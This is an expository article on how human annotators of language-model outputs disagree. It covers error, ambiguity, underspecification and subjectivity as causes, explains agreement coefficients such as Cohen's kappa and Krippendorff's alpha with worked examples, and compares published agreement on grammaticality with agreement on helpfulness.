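# Subjectivity in human annotation of model outputs and its effect on label consistency across tasks

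## What annotators judge and what their disagreement can mean

In human annotation of model outputs, people called annotators read and judge what a language model has written. Each item they judge may be a sentence, a response, or a prompt with two responses. Annotators tend to agree closely on some qualities, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and much less on others, such as which of two answers is more helpful. Developers train and test models on these judgements, so the disagreement affects both the models and their scores. Some researchers treat the disagreement as measurement error, while others treat it as a record of real differences between people.

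The items annotators judge differ in how far a rule can settle them. At one end of the range, anyone who knows the rule of standard written English can check that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" wrongly pairs a plural subject with a singular verb. At the other end is an example that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took from a public dataset, in which a user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider, such as style, in 356 words. The other mostly says, in 53 words, that it depends on personal preference. No comparable rule determines which response is better.

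### Who labels, and for what

Some annotators are crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks through an online platform. Others train for one project, and a few are experts such as doctors or lawyers. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. All ten had struggled with whom to choose, and seven said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A labelling company paid them between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, and they were instructed to follow their own opinion rather than an external standard.

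Developers use such labels mainly to train models, test them and check other graders. In a test, annotators might compare a new model's responses with an older model's, and the new model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, developers often prompt a language model to do the grading instead. They check this automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of items.

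To train a language model on annotators' preferences, developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one, until the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

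The usual training rule, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the chance to about 88 percent. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses this rule, for a reward model built on a language model with 72 billion parameters. In this standard form, the score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who judged them.

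### Three formats

In a rating task, the annotator gives one response a score. In HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, three to five annotators per item scored the overall helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. In a choice task, the annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. In MultiPref, the source of the necklace question, four annotators compared the responses and either called a tie or said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better.

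The third format is the rubric, a written list of criteria, each of which the annotator marks as met or not met. A rubric for the necklace question might include "mentions the recipient's taste", "compares the cost of the two metals" and "stays under 100 words". Whoever writes the last criterion decides how long a good answer should be, so the annotator only has to count words instead of judging the length.

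Ratings and choices record different things. Two annotators may both prefer the long necklace answer, yet one gives it a 5 and the other a 3 because one scores more generously. A choice between the two responses hides that difference in strictness, but it also hides whether either response was any good. Researchers can turn ratings into choices, as Zhang and colleagues did by subtracting one score from the other and treating a one-point gap as a slight preference. They can't recover ratings from choices without asking the annotators again.

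### From several labels to one

Most training and testing procedures expect one label per item, called the gold label, which researchers treat as the correct answer. When several annotators have judged an item, the gold label is often the majority vote, though teams sometimes settle differences by discussion. Harvey and colleagues keep "gold" for labels that usually come from experts and call labels decided by vote "silver", but many authors use "gold" for both. Three of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single gold label, because the project's next step required one.

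A majority vote turns a 5–0 result and a 3–2 result into the same label. Often only one person labels an item, so there is no disagreement to record. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, described it as standard practice for a single person to label the vast majority of items, often more than 90 percent, with a small overlap among annotators for measuring agreement by coefficients such as kappa. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that the major public preference datasets also either have one annotator per item or publish only an aggregated label. Users of these datasets therefore cannot tell which items people would agree on and which they would not.

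### Four causes of a split vote

Suppose that five annotators judge an item and split three to two. At least four different things may have happened.

Two of them may have made an annotation error, a label that the annotator would withdraw on a careful second look. This is easy to do with the keys sentence, because "cabinet is" sounds right to someone reading fast. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators take a second look at their labels. Four annotators decided whether one statement follows from another, for 500 pairs of statements, and wrote a short explanation for every label. At least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written each one. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. In one pair, the premise was that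 a newspaper preprint can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as 5 dollars. One annotator had labeled this a contradiction but later rejected the reasoning, since a low price in some cases does not rule out a high one in others. Across the dataset, annotators still accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations.

Wording is ambiguous when it supports more than one reading. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The grammar allows "that can talk" to describe either the bird or the cage, though the second reading is odd. If a model summarises the sentence as being about a talking bird, an annotator who chose the second reading will mark the summary wrong.

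Underspecification means that the prompt or the instructions leave out something the judgement depends on, so each annotator fills the gap separately. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) uses the example of the query "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on who is asking. The necklace question also leaves this out. An annotator who pictures a buyer with no idea where to start may choose the 356-word answer, while one who pictures somebody standing in the shop may choose the 53-word one. Even the keys sentence is underspecified if the instructions ask for "grammatical" without naming a variety of English, since some dialects allow a singular verb there.

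Labeling is subjective when the right label depends on the annotator's own tastes, values or needs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I hate boomers", a statement everyone understands, though people disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target. In the necklace example, some annotators would prefer a short answer because they like short answers, even if the buyer, the recipient and the budget were fully described.

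In principle, each cause of disagreement can be identified by what would resolve it: a second look for errors, a clarification from the writer for ambiguity, and the missing facts for underspecification. Disagreement that remains after all three is due to subjectivity. In practice, the causes are hard to separate, and researchers use the terms differently. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for gaps in the instructions and "impossibility" for gaps in the item, while Khurana and colleagues call an input ambiguous when it lacks the context needed to determine its meaning.

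A split vote does not show why annotators disagreed. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examines tweets that five crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not offensive. A trained linguist reviewed 1,518 tweets with a three-to-two split and assigned each one the most probable cause of the disagreement.

| Most probable cause | Tweets with a 3–2 split |
|---|---|
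| Subjectivity | 996 |
| Ambiguity | 302 |
| Missing information | 218 |
| Careless labelling | 2 |

These proportions probably don't carry over to other data. The dataset's creators had screened out low-quality workers, which must account for some of the near absence of carelessness, and one would expect values to affect judgments of offensiveness. The linguist also had to infer the causes from the text, without asking the crowd workers. About 40 percent of the tweets in the wider sample fitted more than one category, and a second linguist who repeated part of the work agreed with the first only moderately. But the table shows that any of the four causes can produce the same split.

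### Noise or information

On one view, every item has a single true label, and annotators sometimes get it wrong. If each annotator judges sentences like the keys sentence correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, five annotators will split three to two on about a quarter of them, even though they share the same view of grammar. The majority will still be right on about 94 percent of all such sentences. On this view, splits result from chance errors, and the remedy is more annotators or better ones.

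In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) name a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene as the foundation of this approach. The method estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It can start from the majority vote, work out how often each annotator mistakes one label for another, and then recompute the probable labels with more weight on the reliable annotators. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. Its weakness is that it assumes annotators make errors independently. If the words "cabinet is" mislead most readers in the same way, the majority will be wrong and the misled annotators will look reliable.

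The opposing reading goes back to the article by Aroyo and Welty, who wrote that disagreement "is not noise but signal". They had asked crowd workers which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. For a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everybody chose "treats". Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on another sentence, which reported that with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that this sentence does not clearly express either relation and that the split describes it accurately. They still labelled workers as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agreed with anyone else.

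Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, extended the argument to model testing. They argued that many items have more than one correct answer, and that annotators disagree even on tasks that look objective because of differences between people, features of the text and the circumstances of the moment. They opposed proposals to clean up test data or to test only on items where annotators agree, because doing so might improve scores while hiding the real nature of the task. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objected to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the differing views cannot all be right. She proposed "human label variation" instead, a term that covers plausible differences but not errors. She accepted that a single truth makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird.

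Both sides allow for errors and for easy items. They disagree about the hard items, and the typhus example does not show which side is right. Later models in the tradition of Dawid and Skene give each item its own difficulty, so they too predict more disagreement among annotators on the DDT sentence, but they still assume that it has a right answer.

Chew and colleagues write the two positions as variants of one equation. If the truth is shared, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ reflects a true value $\mu_j$ plus error. If truths are individual, the label reflects $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$ plus error, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how that annotator sees that item. An annotator who picks the short necklace answer in March and again in May is showing something like a $\delta_{ij}$, while one who switches may just be inconsistent. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks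 to contain a mixture.

The positions are further apart in more recent work. Xu and colleagues argue that label variation should be preserved as an end in itself (the "Selbstzweck" of their title) because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves model performance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of the responses are preferences at all. They point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

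## How agreement between annotators is measured

Researchers need to measure label variation whether they regard it as noise or as information. The simplest measure is raw percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators per item, researchers calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree. For example, five annotators form ten pairs. If they split three to two, three pairs agree within the majority and one within the minority, so agreement on that item is 40 percent.

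Raw agreement is easy to understand, but some of it is due to chance. Two annotators who pick at random between two labels will agree on half of the items, or on a third if there are three labels (Artstein and Poesio, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, 2008). Chance agreement can be even higher when one label is rare. In a project described in *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), only about 200 of more than 19,000 words belonged to passages about the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on about 98 percent of the text.

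### Cohen's kappa

Chance-corrected coefficients set the observed agreement against the agreement that luck alone would produce. Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known one, kappa, in 1960. It suits two annotators and labels that have no order:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second annotator gave label $k$. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the agreement the two would reach if they kept their usual label frequencies but assigned labels without looking at the items. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

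Suppose that two annotators judge whether 100 sentences are grammatical, and then choose the more helpful response in 100 preference pairs. Each marks 95 sentences as grammatical, and they agree on 92. In the preference pairs each chooses the first response half the time, and they agree on 80. These totals fix all the counts:

| | Sentences (grammatical or not) | Preference pairs (first or second response) |
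|---|---|---|
| Both chose "grammatical" / "first" | 91 | 40 |
| Only annotator 1 did | 4 | 10 |
| Only annotator 2 did | 4 | 10 |
| Neither did | 1 | 40 |

For grammaticality, the calculation is

$$p_e = 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = \frac{0.015}{0.095} \approx 0.16$$

and for helpfulness it is

$$p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

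The annotators agree more often about grammaticality, but its kappa is much lower because chance alone would have produced 90.5 percent agreement, only 1.5 points less than they reached. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Here, each annotator marked five sentences as ungrammatical, and they had one in common, so that share is 20 percent, close to the kappa of 0.16.

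### More annotators, ordered scales and missing labels

Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two annotators in 1971. It suits unordered labels when every item has the same number of them:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

$N$ is the number of items, $n$ is the number of annotators per item, $n_{ik}$ is the number of annotators who gave item $i$ the label $k$, and $p_k$ is the share of all labels that are $k$. An item with a three-to-two split adds $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.4$ to the sum, the same 40 percent as before.

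Fleiss pooled all annotators' labels to calculate the agreement expected by chance, while Cohen kept each annotator's label frequencies separate. If one annotator picks the first response more often than the other does, Cohen's method gives a lower expected agreement and therefore a higher kappa. The difference is usually small. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, Cohen's method gives 0.348 and pooling gives 0.341. They recommend pooling when the goal is to measure how well other annotators would reproduce the labels.

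Both versions count every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense for ratings. If one annotator gives a response a 5, a second rating of 4 is much closer than a 1. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968 for two annotators and ordered scales, gives each pair of ratings a penalty $w_{kl}$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, p_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, p_{1k}\, p_{2l}}$$

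where $p_{kl}$ is the share of items that the first annotator rated $k$ and the second rated $l$. Linear weights grow with the distance $|k-l|$, and quadratic weights with its square. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap costs a quarter as much as the largest possible gap under linear weights, and a sixteenth as much under quadratic ones. The choice affects the result. For one set of citation counts, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

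Krippendorff's alpha, named after the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, covers all these cases and also copes with missing labels. It divides the observed disagreement by the expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sum_{k,l} \frac{n_{ik}\, n_{il}\, d_{kl}}{m_i - 1}, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{k,l} n_k\, n_l\, d_{kl}$$

Item $i$ has $m_i$ labels, $M$ is the total number of labels, and $n_k$ is the number of times annotators used label $k$. The calculation excludes items with a single label. The distance $d_{kl}$ is 0 for identical labels. For different labels, it is 1 if the labels are unordered and usually the squared difference if they are numerical ratings. In the two worked examples, alpha is 0.16 and 0.60, the same as kappa to two decimals. When two annotators use unordered labels, alpha approaches the pooled version of kappa,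 as the derivation in Artstein and Poesio shows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, incorrectly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case.

| Coefficient | Labels | Annotators | Copes with missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered | Two | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered | Two or more, equally many per item | No |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered | Two | No |
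| Krippendorff's alpha | Unordered, ordered or numerical | Two or more | Yes |

Krippendorff's alpha would suit the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, for example, where some responses have three annotators and others five. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted labels at random from simulated data to test how much missing labels matter. Alpha barely changed even when half of the labels were missing. They could calculate Fleiss' kappa only by discarding every incomplete item, and with half of the labels missing it was off by more than 20 percent.

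### Why coefficients from different tasks are hard to compare

The effect in the grammaticality example also occurs in real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all of them. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

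Agreement coefficients can fall as one label becomes more common, even when the annotators' skill stays fixed. In a simulation in *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) gave every annotator a 10 percent chance of getting any yes-or-no label wrong. The pooled coefficient averaged about 0.63 when the two true labels were equally common and about 0.52 when one of them made up 80 percent. At the same error rate, the formula gives about 0.25 for a set in which 95 percent of the sentences are grammatical. A low kappa on mostly grammatical text is therefore no evidence that people find grammaticality hard to judge.

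Some statisticians have responded by changing the expected agreement. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes it at 0.5 for two labels, so the coefficient becomes $2p_o - 1$. Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of one of the two labels. In the worked examples, either change reverses the order of the two tasks:

| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
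|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

PABAK and AC1 can show agreement well above zero even when annotators agree only by chance. When Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and drew one label 80 percent of the time, the pooled kappa stayed near zero, as it should, but PABAK averaged 0.36 and AC1 0.53. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. They argue that annotators who label almost everything "grammatical" without reading it will agree most of the time, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare label. That seems right for judging whether annotators can tell good sentences from bad ones, but raw agreement directly shows how many labels would change if someone else did the work.

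Merging labels can also raise or lower alpha. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a part unstated. Merging its three labels into two raised alpha in every batch of texts, by between 0.006 and 0.108. In a study reported by Artstein, three annotators labelled what users said to a dialogue system, either with meanings from a long list or as "unknown". Merging all the meanings into a single label reduced the raw disagreement from 0.46 to 0.26, but alpha fell from 0.49 to 0.38 because the annotators were especially unsure when to use "unknown".

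The choice of items can have a large effect on measured agreement. Artstein imagines two people guessing the weights of elephants and mice. They may agree almost perfectly over the whole set even if they can't tell a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one. He found a similar effect when four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.79 overall and 0.79 for direct answers, but only 0.10 for the evasive replies the character gave when it had probably not understood the question, which made up half of the data. By the same logic, a helpfulness dataset that pairs good responses with broken ones will show higher agreement than one that pairs two good responses.

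When all the items are about equally good, alpha can be very low even if annotators give them nearly the same scores. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of justifications by three language models on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average scores for each claim differed by a mean of 0.46 points and were within one point of each other for 92 percent of claims. Alpha was still −0.04, because the items differed too little from one another.

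The answer format also affects the coefficient. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) reports alphas near zero for questions where annotators picked a single option, compared with 0.20 for a full ranking by manipulativeness and 0.12 for an ordered judgement of correctness. Label frequencies again explain part of the gap, because the single choices were heavily skewed.

Allowing ties can make percent agreement and kappa hard to compare, because the two may be calculated on different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 automatic judges with human labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 85 percent of the labels in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, with a kappa of 0.48. Mixtral 8x22B also matched 85 percent in RewardBench, where every pair has one better response, but its kappa was 0.68. Ties are the more likely explanation for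 the larger gap on MT-Bench, since the 85 percent excludes items that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise expected agreement, but balanced labels lower it.

Anyone comparing agreement on two tasks should hold as much as possible constant, including the annotators, the number of options, whether ties are allowed, and the coefficient. They should choose the coefficient before seeing the results. They should also match the label frequencies, for instance by picking sentences so that about half are ungrammatical. Matching how far apart the items are in quality is harder, so it helps to follow Artstein's advice and report agreement separately for each uniform part of the data.

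Existing datasets rarely allow all this, so the next best option is to report the raw agreement, the label frequencies and the agreement on each label alongside the coefficient. Kowalska and colleagues calculate agreement on a label as $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of items that both annotators gave the label, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only the first and only the second did. In the worked example, agreement is 96 percent for "grammatical", 20 percent for "ungrammatical", and 80 percent for each response in the preference pairs. These figures explain the puzzle better than the coefficients of 0.16 and 0.60 do, because they show that the annotators nearly always agree on which sentences are grammatical but hardly ever on which are ungrammatical.

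### Verbal grades and small samples

Many papers describe the coefficient in words, usually taken from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these cut-offs. Krippendorff was much stricter. He allowed only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8, and later called even 0.8 a "pretty low standard". The helpfulness example, at 0.60, is too unreliable to use by Krippendorff's standard, even though it is on the border of "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

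Authors use the terms for grading kappa inconsistently. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) sets out a scale on which anything above 0.6 is "almost perfect", then describes its own kappa of 0.68 as "substantial". Standardizing the terms would not help much, because the grades do not adjust for label frequencies. Agreement between the simulated annotators with a 10 percent error rate would be graded "substantial" on balanced sentences but only "fair" on a set that is 95 percent grammatical.

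A single coefficient also doesn't show how much it depends on a few items. In the grammaticality example, kappa falls from 0.16 to −0.04 if the one sentence that both annotators marked as ungrammatical is removed, and rises to 0.33 if one annotator changes one label so that they have two such sentences in common. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the coefficient is. Researchers usually compute it by bootstrapping: they draw 100 sentences at random from the 100, allowing repeats, recalculate the coefficient, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. About 37 percent of such draws will miss the one shared ungrammatical sentence, which puts kappa at zero or below, so the interval includes zero. These data therefore cannot show that the annotators recognise ungrammatical sentences at all. For helpfulness, the interval runs from roughly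 0.44 to 0.76.

Zapf and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time, especially with 200 items. The older textbook formula for Fleiss' kappa usually gave intervals that were too narrow. Even a good interval accounts only for variation from the choice of items, and the choice of annotators can matter more. In the dataset of unstated arguments, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches with the same guidelines, mainly because different people had labelled them.

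### What a coefficient cannot show

Suppose three teams of two annotators each produce the helpfulness counts above, with 80 agreements and 20 disagreements, so kappa is 0.60 for every team. The teams disagree for different reasons. In the first, both annotators have the same idea of a helpful response but are tired, and each picks the wrong response about 11 percent of the time. In the second, the instructions don't mention length, and the annotators interpret them differently on 20 pairs where one response is much longer. In the third, the instructions are clear and neither annotator makes mistakes, but on those same 20 pairs one prefers short answers and the other prefers detail.

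Annotators may disagree because of error, unclear instructions or subjectivity. A single split vote does not show which of these caused it, and neither does an agreement coefficient, because every formula in this section uses only counts of labels.

High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because annotators can share a mistake. The clearest example in Norman and colleagues is an automatic judge, Qwen 3 8B, which gave almost the same verdicts on every run, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen chose one position in about 69 percent of its verdicts.

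## Agreement on grammaticality and on helpfulness compared

Published figures show that annotators agree more on which sentences are grammatical than on which responses are helpful, but the gap is smaller than expected if grammaticality were objective and helpfulness subjective. In several studies where the same people rated both the language and the content of the same texts, they agreed less about the language.

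### Judging sentences

In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) built the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) from 10,657 English example sentences in textbooks, articles and other works by linguists. Linguists use such examples to show what a grammar allows, and they mark each one as acceptable ("They can sing") or unacceptable ("many evidence was provided"). To find out whether other people would give the same labels, Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, judge 200 of the sentences.

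On average, a student agreed with the published label on 86.1 percent of the sentences. A majority vote of the five students raised agreement only to 87 percent, so it contradicted 13 percent of the labels. The students agreed more with one another than with the linguists who wrote the examples, since each matched the group's majority on 93 percent of the sentences on average. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that scanning errors affect 1 to 2 percent of the corpus, and they attribute the remaining eleven points of disagreement to missing context and to dialect differences between the students and the linguists. CoLA counts "The men would have been all working" as acceptable, for example, which some readers will find odd.

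The 93 percent overstates how often two students agreed, because each student's own vote counts towards the majority. The true figure lies between 86 percent, if every dissenting student was alone against the other four, and about 90 percent, if dissenters always came in twos.

CoLA also leaves out many of the cases people would argue about. Linguists usually design their examples to be clearly good or clearly bad, and Warstadt and colleagues dropped those the original author had marked with a question mark. They also dropped sentences that break only a rule taught at school, such as not ending a sentence with a preposition. Someone who marks grammatical errors in a chatbot's response still has to decide whether such a preposition counts as an error. CoLA is harder to judge than ordinary text in one respect, though, because many of its unacceptable sentences differ only slightly from acceptable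 ones.

Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023) built a similar corpus for Japanese, *JCoLA*, and found lower agreement when crowd workers checked it. On 200 sentences from textbooks and handbooks, individual workers matched the published label 75.9 percent of the time, and their majority vote matched it 79.5 percent of the time. About 83 percent of the textbook sentences in the corpus are labeled "acceptable", so a worker who accepted every sentence would probably have scored higher than both. Voting removed little of the disagreement, which suggests that much of it was between the workers as a group and the linguists.

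The workers also judged 1,751 sentences from journal articles, and the majority contradicted the label on 380, or 22 percent. Someya and colleagues deleted those 380. On the rest, individual workers matched the label 85.4 percent of the time. This rate is similar to the one for CoLA, but it covers only sentences on which the majority agreed with the linguists. Before the test, Someya and colleagues had also removed any sentence whose source noted that speakers disagree about it.

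In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,284 instances of "in", "on" and "at" from interviews with advanced learners of English whose first language is Spanish. A human annotator had marked each preposition as right or wrong and corrected the wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, matched the annotator on 93.61 percent of instances. This is agreement between a model and a person, so it does not show how often two people would agree.

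Tichý and colleagues reviewed the mismatches and rarely found a plain mistake on either side. The annotator had corrected "I have been in Belfast" and "buy something in McDonald's", which the model had accepted and which are possible in some contexts. Some of the annotator's other corrections reflected only regional variety or style, such as changing "a tour in the centre of Europe" to "a tour around the centre of Europe". The original annotation had no detailed criteria for what counted as an error. On these items, the annotator's and the model's judgments in effect reflected different standards of English, much as the students' and the linguists' did in CoLA.

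### Judging responses

The first large projects on training language models from human choices came from OpenAI. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators picked the best of four texts, such as the best summary of a Reddit post or the story continuation with the most positive sentiment. On these two tasks, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, but with their hired annotators on only 46 percent of the summaries and 38 percent of the sentiment items. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that these choices lack an "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the options are similar. Many of the options were similar because the same model had written them.

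OpenAI's follow-up project put much more effort into its annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to choose the better of two summaries. They gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. When the same model wrote both summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with the annotators 77 percent.

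How often researchers agreed depended on which two summaries they were comparing. They agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning, and about 80 percent of the time when a person had written one and an earlier model the other. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95 percent of the time.

A wider range of tasks did not lower agreement for InstructGPT, whose annotators compared responses to all kinds of prompts, from brainstorming to question answering. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which had not taken the same screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

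These percentages are hard to compare directly because the number of options differs. The table below corrects for chance agreement in the same way as kappa. The correction assumes that annotators choosing between texts picked each position equally often, and that the students accepted about 70 percent of the sentences, as in the published labels.

| Judgement | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected |
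|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence acceptable or not (Warstadt and colleagues) | Two students | 86–90% | 58% | 0.66–0.75 |
| Best of four texts (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two researchers | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researcher and annotator | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
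| Better of two responses (InstructGPT) | Two training annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Better of two responses (InstructGPT) | Two annotators in the second group | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

After the correction, the researchers' 60 percent agreement in 2019 is equivalent to their 73 percent in 2020. The hired annotators' agreement with them changed much more, rising from 0.28 to 0.54. Training probably explains much of that rise, but the items also differed, and Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison that either person had called a tie, which must have raised their figures. The linguistics students' agreement on acceptability is still clearly higher than any agreement on overall quality, although two students disagree on at least a tenth of the sentences and two people comparing responses agree far more often than chance.

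The 95 percent agreement after discussion doesn't establish that the researchers' disagreements were mostly oversights. The researchers were also working out a common standard for their project, so some of them may have given up a preference for the sake of consistency. Without that goal, the agreement would be stronger evidence of oversights, because people who differ only in taste would have no reason to change their minds when they hear the other side.

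Stiennon and colleagues also found that the majority label of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a single annotator. This looks like evidence for random error, since voting cancels errors out. Suppose that everyone independently picks the generally favoured summary 83 percent of the time. Two people will then agree on

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$$

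of the pairs. A majority of three picks the favoured summary about 92 percent of the time, so it agrees with a fourth person on

$$0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$$

of them. That is close to what Stiennon and colleagues observed. The arithmetic is the same, however, whether the 17 percent are mistakes or sincere preferences for the other summary. A majority vote predicts what most people will choose in both cases.

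### Several qualities of the same texts

The comparisons so far mix up the quality in question with the people who judged it and the texts they judged. It is better to look at studies in which the same annotators rated several qualities of the same texts. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper behind the dataset of that name, reports weighted kappa with quadratic weights for five attributes:

| Attribute | Initial ratings | Three closest ratings | Final data, without disputed responses |
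|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

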